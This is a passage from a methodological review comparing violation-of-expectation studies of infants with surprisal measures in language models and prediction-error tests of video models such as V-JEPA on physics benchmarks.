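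The objection about fear and disgust is weaker than it looks, because in good experiments the extra looking disappears when a control removes the violation. To explain that, fear would have to appear and disappear with the violation. Paulus also recommends eye tracking as potentially less speculative, but the false-belief studies that failed to replicate with toddlers used eye trackers.

A more serious objection is that no failure can count against the method. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants might miss a violation they are able to detect, including events that move too fast, too many trials, tiredness and stress. Researchers have confirmed some of these explanations with new experiments. For instance, 15-month-olds noticed when a person pretended to drink from the wrong cup, but not when the containers were shoes. They did notice with shoes after first watching the person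 pretend to drink from one. As in the dispute over habituation trials, an explanation that nobody has tested does not answer the objection.

Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, defend the method on the grounds that different measures agree. After unexpected events, infants look longer, turn more often to other people for information and show changes in brain activity linked to detecting errors. They also explore objects differently. In an experiment by Stahl and Feigenson, 11-month-olds who had seen an object pass through a wall were more likely to bang it, and those who had seen one float were more likely to drop it. In a later study, infants lost their special interest in the object once they saw that the wall had a hole in it.

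Stahl and Kibbe accept that some VoE findings may be false, but argue that failures in one area do not invalidate the method everywhere. This is a reasonable reply to a proposal to abandon it altogether. Psychologists still use the method. *Amazed or Amused* (2026), for example, investigates how social context affects whether infants stare at odd physical events or laugh at them.

### When agreement is independent evidence

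Agreement across measures is stronger evidence when the measures are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose infants look longer at an event 80% of the time if they hold an expectation that it violates, and 20% of the time if they do not. A longer look then favors the expectation by 4 to 1. If a pupil response has the same error rates and its errors are independent of those in looking time, the two together favor the expectation by 16 to 1. But if the two measures always err together, perhaps because a bright patch in the display affects both, the evidence stays at 4 to 1.

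The brain evidence that Stahl and Kibbe cite is not fully independent of looking times. Berger and colleagues showed 7-month-olds events based on Wynn's addition and subtraction experiment, and found a different brain response to wrong numbers of objects. But according to Margoni and colleagues, the analysis covered only infants who had looked longer at the wrong outcomes. The finding holds for those infants, but to show that looking and brain activity go together, the study would also have needed to find a weaker response in the infants who had not looked longer.

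The banging and dropping results are better evidence. A preference for bright or unfamiliar displays could explain why infants looked longer and explored more, but not why they matched their actions to the principle each object had seemed to break, dropping the floating object and banging the one that had passed through a wall.

Agreement between measures is weak support for the method unless disagreement counts against it. Margoni and colleagues suggest that pupils and brain potentials mainly reflect an infant's detection of a violation, while looking and exploration reflect the later attempt to understand it. This could explain why an infant's pupils respond to an event that the infant does not look at for longer. It does not explain what Michel and colleagues found, because brain activity and pupil size should both reflect detection, yet only brain activity clearly responded to the pictures.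 Anyone who counts the brain response as support for the method should also count the pupil result against it, unless a larger study finds that pupils at this age do respond to such pictures.

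## Surprisal as a measure of what a language model expects

Researchers can compute surprisal exactly, so they do not need dozens of subjects to know that a difference is real, as they do with looking times. The difference may still not hold for other sentences, and its cause is often unclear.

### From a text to a difference

The surprisal of a whole text x is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens:

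S(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum says little by itself, so researchers usually compare the two members of a matched pair.

The sentences "She left the soup on the stove, and it boiled" and "She left the soup on the stove, and it froze" differ only in the last word, so the earlier tokens have the same surprisal in both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those tokens total 24 bits and that the model gives "boiled" a probability of 1/16 and "froze" a probability of 1/512. The last words then add 4 and 9 bits, for totals of 28 and 33 bits. The 5-bit difference means that the model gives the first sentence 32 times the probability of the second.

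If the sentences differed earlier, for example with "stove" in one and "freezer" in the other, every later token could also differ in surprisal. The researcher would then have to decide whether to compare whole sentences or only the last word.

The 5 bits may arise because the model expects a stove to heat soup, but they could also arise because "froze" is a rarer word or because "stove" and "boiled" often appear together in recipes.

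### What a matched pair cancels

Linguists have used matched pairs on a large scale to test whether models have learned grammar. Critics object that probability and grammaticality are different things. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would have written it before 1957.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how pairs can get around this problem. They treat a sentence's probability as the result of two hidden causes, the message m that a writer wants to convey and whether the writer makes a grammatical mistake. For a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, they derive approximately

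log P(grammatical) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) = log P(m) + log ε + c

where ε is the small probability of a mistake and c is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the mistake.

The subtraction works only if both sentences convey the same message. Even a good model might give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

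The theory predicts that surprisal will work much better within pairs than across unrelated sentences. In the English tests, models gave the grammatical member of a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, even the best of five scoring formulas scored a random grammatical sentence better than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

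In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object that researchers put only grammatical mistakes in such pairs. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the endings. "Water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd but possible, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as something to drink. If surprisal singled out bad grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have raised it most. In all eight models, the nonsensical endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones. The odd endings raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

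This does not refute Hu and colleagues, since "cold laptops" changes the message and their equation predicts that the message will matter. The three kinds of ending are also poorly matched, because "laptops" introduces an unlikely word while "water cold" only reorders likely ones. But Leivada and colleagues are right that a surprisal difference does not reveal its cause. A researcher can infer the cause only from how the pair was built, whether it is an expectation about soup or a rule of grammar.

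### Rare words and long words

A rare word has high surprisal in almost any sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measures how much this matters by rebuilding a standard test of 67 grammatical contrasts with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words each occur at most about once in six million words of English, and produce sentences such as "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself."

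Sentences became less probable as their words became rarer in every base model tested. (A base model has had only its initial training on existing text.) But the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable than the ungrammatical one fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words. Rarity raised the surprisal of both sentences in a pair, so most of its effect cancelled out.

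The larger declines came in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word. A porter can lug a trunk, so the trunk can be "lugged by" someone, but nothing can be "lolled by" anyone. A model that has rarely seen "loll" may not have learned this. If so, the decline reflects a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a fault in the measure.

Rarity cancels only if the words that differ within the pair are about equally rare. If they aren't, a researcher can subtract each word's baseline surprisal, which depends only on how common the word is, from its surprisal in the sentence. Suppose that "boiled" has a baseline of 15 bits and "froze" one of 17. In the stove sentence, "boiled" has a surprisal of 4 bits, which is 11 below its baseline, and "froze" has a surprisal of 9 bits, which is 8 below. The raw difference between the words is 5 bits and the corrected difference is 3, so rarity accounted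 for 2 bits.

Length creates a similar problem, because every additional token adds surprisal. Researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect. Models usually split rare words into several tokens, and the first may make the rest easy to predict. If a common word is one token with 6 bits, and a rare word is two tokens with 9 bits and 1 bit, the rare word has the higher total (10 bits) but the lower average (5 bits), so which word looks more expected depends on the formula. Choosing words with the same number of tokens is safer, as is checking that the total and the average rank the words in the same order.

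The way models divide text into tokens can also distort the probability of a single word. Many models attach the space between words to the front of the next token. The token for "car" can therefore be the whole word or the start of "carpet", and its probability covers both cases. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) corrects this by including the probability that a space follows. This correction reduced the extra difficulty that surprisal predicts when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one a reader first assumed. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) argues for the more thorough solution of computing surprisal over characters, so that the division into tokens no longer matters.

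### Several wordings of one answer

A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so different ways of saying the same thing take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gave the example of "computer" and "PC". If a multiple-choice test lists only one of them as the right answer, the model can give it a lower probability than a wrong answer that has no common synonym.

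*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates this with a question whose correct answer is "whirlpool bath" and whose wrong answers include "puddle". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.1, "hot tub" 0.3 and "puddle" 0.2. If "hot tub" is not among the choices, "puddle" has the lowest surprisal, even though the two terms for the correct idea have a combined probability of 0.4, twice that of "puddle".

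Holtzman and colleagues adjust for how likely each answer was before the model saw the question:

score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | kind of task)

If the model assigns "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.001 and "puddle" 0.01 given the task alone, their scores are 100 and 20, so the right answer, "whirlpool bath", scores higher. But this score measures how much the question raised an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is under the model.

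Sometimes no correction is necessary. The 2023 paper points out that competing wordings cannot change the result if all the unlisted answers together have less probability than the gap between the top two choices. If the listed answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the unlisted answers share only 0.1, which is too little to close the gap of 0.3. In the whirlpool example, the gap is 0.1 and the unlisted answers have 0.7, so competition could easily reverse the order.

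### Repetition in the context

A word's surprisal usually falls after the word has appeared in the text, much as an infant's looking time falls during habituation. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that this happens even when the earlier word is irrelevant. They showed five models either a statement like "Japan is in Asia" or a single random word, such as "Promotion", and then asked them to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of". In both cases, the word the models had just seen became more probable as the answer.

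Some of these words became 10 to 100 times more probable, which lowers their surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits. An effect of that size could produce or hide the whole 5-bit difference in the soup example. No belief about Greece could explain why "Promotion" became more probable as the name of a continent. The content of the earlier text still mattered, because false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

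*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. When the prompt contains "Tokyo is part of France", the models assign that sentence a higher probability as an answer to the question of which country Tokyo is in. A researcher who took low surprisal as a sign of belief might conclude that the model now believes Tokyo is in France.

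The models' freely written answers also got worse. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of such questions correctly without any added statement and 22.4% after a false one. Accuracy also fell, to 44.7%, after true statements about something else, such as "Paris is part of France", which provide no evidence about Tokyo. Copying from the prompt explains at least that part of the decline better than a change of belief does. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version, which developers had trained further to follow requests, fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% after true statements and to 55.3% after false ones.

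Liu and Chu also traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In six models, repeating a sentence raised its log probability per token by an average of 2.02. The increase fell to 1.11 when the selected heads, 2% to 4% of the total, were switched off, but was 2.01 when the same number of randomly chosen heads were switched off. Switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points when no statement was added, so the models could still recall most of the facts.

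Most researchers control for repetition by changing the text. They can mention both possible answers equally often and vary which one comes last. They can also put the same passage before both members of a pair and check that the difference remains, as *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) did for grammar. But this does not control for repetition if the passage contains only one of the two critical words.

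### Word association and knowledge of the world

A researcher can test whether a model uses the situation a text describes by varying the situation as well as the outcome. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) does this by pairing each of two contexts with the same two targets. The table applies this design to the soup, with invented surprisals in bits.

| Where she left the soup | "boiled" | "froze" | "froze" minus "boiled" |
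|---|---|---|---|
| On the stove | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| In the freezer | 10 | 1 | −9 |

A model that ignored the context and gave "boiled" a higher probability only because it is the more common word might have a difference of 3 bits in both rows. It would pass the stove pair and fail the freezer pair. The change between the rows, 14 bits in the table and zero for that model, is therefore a better measure than either row alone. Kotovsky and Baillargeon used the same strategy with infants by keeping the test events fixed and changing what the infants had seen before.

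But a model could pass this test too without any grasp of temperature, because "freezer" is associated with "froze" and "stove" with "boiled". In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one has the stronger word association. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket either from "the explorer", which is unlikely but possible, or from "the brake", which is impossible but more closely related to cars.

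The models did well when the test compared a typical event with an impossible one that used an unrelated word. When it compared an unlikely event that used an unrelated word with an impossible event that used a related word, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. In one family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), neither greater size nor longer training raised performance above chance. The test covered only impossible events in which an object does something only a person or animal can do, and it used 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs.

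This shows that a sentence's probability reflects word association as well as knowledge of what is possible, and that association can outweigh that knowledge. The models may still know that brakes cannot write tickets, and might answer correctly if asked. Testing only the easier pairs would have made their knowledge of what is possible look more reliable than it did on the harder pairs.

Other comparisons with people show a similarly loose connection between surprisal and judgments about the world. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), surprisal overall followed people's ratings of how likely events were. But it varied widely among impossible events, most of which people rated as having almost no chance of happening. Sentences can differ in how probable they are as text even when the events they describe are equally impossible.

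In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), Turkish speakers read sentences in which a description could apply to either of two nouns. They chose one particular reading 65.2% of the time when general knowledge favored it and 26.3% of the time when it did not. A small Turkish model's probabilities favored that reading 30% of the time in both cases.

### Probable text and true statements

Even with a pair that avoids all these confounds, surprisal would measure what a base model expects people to write. Suppose that after "A goldfish's memory lasts three", a base model gives "seconds" a probability of 1/2 (1 bit of surprisal) and "months" a probability of 1/32 (5 bits). Goldfish can remember things for months, but people often repeat the three-second myth, so the model would be making a good prediction about text. It could make the same prediction whether or not anything inside it represented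 the myth as false.

In Hu and colleagues' equations, P(m) is likewise the probability that somebody expresses a message, not the probability that the message is true. These probabilities often differ, because people repeat entertaining falsehoods and rarely write down what everyone knows.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes to measure factual knowledge by comparing the surprisal of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". A lower surprisal for "Paris" would show that the model has learned the association, but not that it distinguishes what is true from what people usually say, because the two are the same here. Testing for that distinction requires facts that contradict a popular claim.

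The context can also change which answer is more probable. After "A biology textbook explains that", the same model might assign a higher probability to "months" than to "seconds". This would be evidence that the model has information about which kinds of text are accurate. But the researcher would still need a reason other than the probabilities to conclude that the textbook continuation reflects the model's own belief better than the everyday one does.

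Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes what the probabilities mean. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and reward the replies they prefer. The probability of a reply then reflects the model's tendency to give it, rather than a forecast of what a human writer would put next. If "months" becomes more probable after post-training, the developers may have taught the model to say what it already represented as true, or they may have just rewarded that answer. Rewarding caution or politeness can also change a reply's surprisal without changing what the model represents about goldfish.

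For ordinary sentences, the change may be small. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that instruction tuning did not drastically alter how well probabilities tracked plausibility, although it sometimes moved them further from people's judgments. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, so this finding may not hold for newer models.

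### False beliefs in 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used many of these controls to test whether models track what a character in a story knows. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is gone. When he comes back, he should think the wine is still in the garage. In a matched version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so he should know it is in the fridge. The infant false-belief experiments by Onishi and Baillargeon had a similar structure.

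At the end of a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the", the researchers calculated

log odds = log p(original location) − log p(new location)

This is the difference in surprisal between the two words, apart from the choice of logarithm base. A positive value means that the model assigns "garage" a higher probability than "fridge".

Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence described what the character "thinks" or where the character "looks". Every passage mentioned each location twice. The log odds compared the same two words in every version of a story, so the words' frequency, length and division into tokens could not explain a change between versions.

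In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds changed reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. Changing in the right direction is a weaker requirement than giving the right answer. If a model's log odds were 3 when David was away and 1 when he was present, they would change in the right direction, but the model would favor the garage both times and be correct in only half the passages.

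By that stricter standard, the models averaged 56.4% and the best reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the comparison group each completed one passage and were correct about 82.7% of the time. The models' accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. In a separate test of larger models, the best reached 73.4%. All the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the researchers acknowledge that the strongest closed models might do better.

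Some models might have done poorly because completing a sentence is an unnatural task for an assistant. To test this, the researchers presented the same stories as questions to the 21 instruction-tuned models, but average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For every model, including what the character had seen improved the prediction of people's answers, even after they controlled for the log odds. People were evidently using something about the character's knowledge that these probabilities did not capture.

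Separately, both people and models leaned more toward the original location when the final sentence said "thinks" than when it said "looks for". This is probably because writers often use "thinks" for false beliefs, as in "John thinks it's Tuesday". The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models, whereas people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language could be enough to produce the effect of "thinks" but does not fully explain how people keep track of beliefs.

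The effect of "thinks" also shows why the matched versions matter. If the researchers had used only stories in which the character was away, and ended them all with "thinks", the verb would have pushed the models toward the right answer even if their predictions didn't depend on what the character saw. The versions in which the character was present reveal the verb's effect, because there it pushes the models toward the wrong answer.

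The results indicate that at least 14 of the models expected different words depending on whether the story said the character was present. This is an expectation about text, and the models might have learned only that stories in which someone leaves tend to end with that person looking in the old place. Trott and colleagues accept that models may use such shortcuts.

To argue that a model represents what David believes, researchers would need stories in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, David could leave the house but watch through the window as Marta moves the wine. If surprisal were lower for "fridge" in that version, and for "garage" when the curtains are closed, that would be much better evidence that the model tracks what David knows. It would not be evidence about whether the model itself believes anything about the wine.

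## Prediction error in video models

Researchers have a video model predict what comes next and measure how far the prediction is from what then appears. They use this prediction error because video has no fixed vocabulary like the one that lets a language model give every possible next token a probability. They show the model an impossible event and a matched possible one, as psychologists do with infants, and count the model as correct if its error is larger for the impossible event.

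### From frames to a prediction error

Many of these tests use V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that consists of two neural networks. An encoder turns video into a representation, a list of numbers for each small patch of the picture. A predictor estimates the representation of a part of the video hidden from the encoder. During training, developers hide blocks of ordinary videos and adjust the networks until the predictions come close to the representations of the hidden parts, without labeling any events as possible or impossible.

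V-JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves behind a rolling ball. If it kept them, errors about the leaves could outweigh an error about the ball.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used V-JEPA in a VoE test without training it further. They encode a few frames as context, and the predictor estimates the representation of the frames that follow. Then they encode what actually followed and calculate

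prediction error = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations. If the model predicted (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the actual representation was (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), the error would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4. The researchers repeat this calculation along the video, moving two frames at a time, and average the errors.

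The differences in prediction error between impossible and possible videos are small. In tests of whether objects keep existing when hidden, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Errors varied more than this among the possible videos, because some scenes are harder to predict. Comparing matched pairs removes that variation. On a large hidden test set, the possible video had the higher average error in only 0.28% of matched pairs, compared with 38% of unmatched pairs.

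Using the largest error in each video instead of the average reduced the second figure to 19%, compared with 24% for people judging single videos. The largest error depends less on how hard the rest of the scene is to predict than the average does.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks. IntPhys has computer-generated scenes in which, for example, an object disappears behind a screen. GRASP is also computer-generated and covers ten principles, including gravity and support. InfLevel-lab has videos of real events. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%.

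But 50% is not always the right baseline. If the impossible videos in a benchmark also contain more movement, a model could have larger errors on them without any expectation about physics. The researchers therefore ran the same test on 20 untrained networks with V-JEPA's structure but random internal settings. The table compares their average accuracy with that of five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA.

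| Benchmark and principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, hidden objects persist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP, hidden objects persist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP, unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP, dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| InfLevel-lab, hidden objects persist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

An untrained network has learned nothing about falling objects, so its 58.4% on support must come from surface features of the videos. The trained networks scored far higher on support, so those features alone do not explain their results. The trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones on collisions, or on solidity, the principle behind the drawbridge experiment.

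The solidity and gravity tests on InfLevel-lab begin with a clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, accuracy rose, but it rose for the untrained networks too. In the videos now labelled impossible, an object falls through the cup and bounces on the table, while in those labelled possible, nothing more happens after the drop. The bounce is harder to predict even if the model knows nothing about cups.

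For infants, Garrido and colleagues rely on a different safeguard, habituation trials, which they say in a footnote typically limit low-level explanations of looking "to some degree". The drawbridge dispute over familiarity preferences doesn't support even that much trust in them.

### Choosing the context length

A researcher has to decide how many frames V-JEPA receives before it predicts. Garrido and colleagues chose the number that gave the highest accuracy for each principle, and did the same for the other models. They present the results as the best performance each model can reach.

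Picking the best of several scores raises the result even when the model is only guessing. A model that guesses on 60 pairs will average 50%, but the best of five independent attempts will average about 57%. The real inflation is probably smaller because the attempts share the same videos. Still, researchers who pick the best score have the same kind of freedom as psychologists who decide after an experiment how many habituation trials infants needed.

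This choice cannot explain the IntPhys score. For IntPhys, the researchers avoided the choice by taking the smallest error across all context lengths at each starting point, and V-JEPA was about as accurate on the hidden test set. Using a two-frame context for every benchmark also lowered V-JEPA's overall accuracy only slightly. Scores on GRASP depended most on context length, for the untrained networks as well as V-JEPA, so the 66% is the least secure of the three results.

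### A shortcut the baseline missed

In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that the original IntPhys videos contained a shortcut in the way they were rendered, and rebuilt the benchmark without it. The best models they tested scored only about 71% on the new version, including V-JEPA 2, a later model that had scored 87% on the original.

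The untrained networks scored about 51% on the original IntPhys, so their results did not reveal this flaw. An untrained baseline reveals only the cues that a random network responds to. Training on ordinary video can make a network sensitive to regularities in light, texture and motion, so it may respond to a flaw that a random network misses.

IntPhys was designed to prevent shortcuts. Its scenes come in sets of four videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor, uses the same design. In one of its scenes, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it.

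| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | possible | impossible |
| Brick in the way | impossible | possible |

A model whose prediction error rises with any change of course will be right in the first row and wrong in the second, so it will score 50%. The design therefore cancels any cue tied to one outcome, but not a cue that appears in every impossible video, such as a trace left by the way those videos were made.

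### How current models do on harder tests

IntPhys 2 has more realistic scenes and keeps objects out of sight for longer. The original V-JEPA scored 53.75% on it, down from 98.3%. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, and people scored 96.4%.

Even these scores are somewhat generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On a separate set that they ran only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Su, LeGris and colleagues got 52% from V-JEPA 2 on the same benchmark in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). They also trained a V-JEPA model on video from head cameras worn by young children, and it scored 50%. In the examples they plotted, prediction errors rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could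 decide which average was higher.

A video model may score poorly even if it has expectations about physics. If it has lost track of a hidden ball, it cannot predict where the ball should reappear, and Bordes and colleagues think memory is one likely cause of the decline. Defenders of the infant method explain many failures in a similar way. This explanation is easier to test in video models, because a researcher can shorten the time an object is hidden without changing anything else.

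Multimodal models, language models that also accept images or video, predict text rather than frames, so researchers usually have to ask them which video is impossible. The best in the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6% on IntPhys 2. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested the much newer Gemini-4 Argon on IntPhys-X, where a model must match a sound to the event that produced it. The model averaged 65.3% on the simpler tasks, compared with 94.8% for people. One harder task uses sounds to describe how someone shuffles three cups, one of which covers a ball. People found the ball 84% of the time, while no model did better than chance.

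Argon's results also depended on the type of recording. It matched sounds to materials correctly in 79.0% of real recordings but in 58.5% of synthetic pairs that differed only in material. The researchers suspect that it recalls how familiar objects usually sound. If so, testing it only on real recordings would have made its understanding of materials look much better than it is, in the same way that easy sentence pairs can make word association look like knowledge of the world.

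The same tests included a model scored by prediction error, which had the opposite problem. It correctly judged whether sound and picture were synchronized in 88.2% of real clips but only 43.5% of synthetic ones. Below-chance accuracy means its prediction error tended to be lower for the wrong match. The synthetic clips were unlike its training videos, and a linking hypothesis that works for familiar material may fail for unfamiliar material.

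### Where and when the error arises

Averaging prediction error over a whole video discards information about where the error occurred. If a ball passes through a wall on the left while the model poorly predicts a shadow on the right, a higher average does not show that the model responded to the ball.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and moments in which the possible and impossible videos in each pair visibly differ because of the violation. They then subtracted the model's prediction error on the possible video from its error on the impossible one, once for the marked region and once for everything the model had predicted. They counted a positive difference as correct.

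In one pair, the local score was +0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169. The global score is a weighted average:

global = w × local + (1 − w) × rest

where w is the share of the prediction that falls in the marked region. Suppose that w is 10%. The region then contributes 0.1 × 0.0691 = 0.0069, and the rest of the picture must average −0.0265 to bring the total down to −0.0169. The model's error was higher for the impossible event where the violation occurred, but smaller differences across the remaining 90% of the picture outweighed it.

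Another pair had a local score of −0.0318 and a global score of +0.0007. With the same w, an average score of only +0.0044 elsewhere would make the global answer correct even though the local one is wrong.

These examples come from an early checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. Xu and Cai were training a V-JEPA model on video from head cameras worn by infants and young children, and tested it on 150 pairs.

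| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that an ordinary VoE test would count as successes, 19 had no support from the local score, which covers the region where the violation took place. This checkpoint was right on only 44% of pairs by the global score and 47% by the local score, so the results don't show how often the two would disagree in a model that performs well.

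Agreement between the local and global scores fell from about 89% before training to about 59% at step 12,000, then returned to about 89% by the end. The formula suggests that this happened because the two scores must have the same sign when the area outside the marked region contributes almost nothing. In an example from Xu and Cai, the differences outside that region became negative partway through training and then returned to around zero.

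Accuracy on these pairs was still near 50% at the end. High agreement between the scores is therefore not evidence of understanding, because they can agree on wrong answers and often did before the model had learned anything.

Xu and Cai also found that the model's "confidence" in its local judgments grew, measured as the average score on pairs that both methods got right. Because this average leaves out wrong answers, it can grow even if accuracy doesn't improve. If a model's scores were +0.01 and −0.01 early in training and +0.05 and −0.05 later, its confidence would be five times higher, but its accuracy would still be 50%.

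Measuring prediction error only around the violation does not always raise scores or favor better models. On tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, a model trained on children's head-camera video fell from about 80% with the global measure to 54% with the local one, while a larger model trained on internet video rose from about 68% to 73%. The first model's high global score came largely from prediction error away from the violation.

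Prediction error can mislead even when it is measured only in the region where the violation occurs. In one IntPhys pair, three models had larger errors in that region for the possible event. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video showed an object moving there and the impossible one did not. Empty background is easy to predict, so an object's disappearance can lower the error even in a model that predicted the object would be there. Measuring error locally excludes error from elsewhere in the scene, but the two videos still show different things in the measured region.

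### Physics or irregular change

In impossible events, objects tend to vanish, jump or change direction abruptly and without a cause, and a model might have larger errors on any sudden change. Comparison with an untrained baseline doesn't rule this out, because a model can learn from ordinary video that things usually change smoothly. Localizing the error doesn't rule it out either, because the sudden change happens exactly where the violation does.

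Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, tested how well smoothness alone distinguishes impossible videos from possible ones. They used four image encoders never trained on video or physics. Each encoder represents the frames one at a time, and a simple formula measures how unevenly the representation changes from frame to frame. On IntPhys 2, this measure identified the impossible video in 58.8% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the encoder, at least as often as V-JEPA 2.

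When the team followed whichever encoder gave the most extreme score on each pair, accuracy rose to 93.3%. If the encoders' mistakes were independent, at least one of the four would be right on about 98% of pairs, and no rule for choosing among them could do better than that. Coming so close to this limit is surprising for encoders that are individually not far above chance, so the single-encoder results are a safer basis for comparison.

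Internò and colleagues do not claim that the encoders represent physics. Their measure gives the same value when a video runs backward, so it cannot distinguish a video of a glass breaking from the same video in reverse. If a measure like this matches V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2, that score is evidence of at most sensitivity to uneven change.

Their method also works on videos where prediction error is hard to use. Many video generators start from a text description, and *LikePhys* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to give them a few frames and compare their predictions with the frames that follow. The benchmark instead compares the likelihoods a generator assigns to a possible and an impossible video. Twelve generators assigned the possible video a higher likelihood in only 39% to 56% of pairs, while the single encoders identified the impossible one in 78% to 81% of pairs.

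A more direct control adds a sudden change that breaks no law of motion. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small model trained to predict how simple scenes change when an agent acts. In some videos an object jumped to a random place, and in others it abruptly changed color. The jump reliably raised prediction error in all three environments, while the color change raised it less, and not reliably.

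This parallels the attempt in infant studies to separate an unexpected event from perceptual novelty, and it counts against the idea that every sudden change has the same effect. But a jump may alter the representation more than a color change does, especially in a model whose training rewarded tracking positions. It is also debatable whether a color change is merely novel or also an unexpected event. GRASP counts color changes as violations, on the principle that objects do not change color by themselves.

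### The same videos for infants and networks

Most of these tests only borrow their design from infant research, but the Baby Intuitions Benchmark allows a direct comparison between infants and models. In its six tasks, simple shapes move around a grid toward objects. For *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 58 infants aged 11 months, in 288 sessions, and to three kinds of neural network. They compared the infants' looking times with each network's largest prediction error in any frame.

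In one task, a shape repeatedly went to one of two objects, in about the same place each time. The objects then swapped places. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object, now in the old location, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The networks had larger errors when the shape went to the original object in its new location. The earlier movements were consistent with either goal, but infants apparently expected the shape to go to the same object, while the networks predicted that it would go to the same location.

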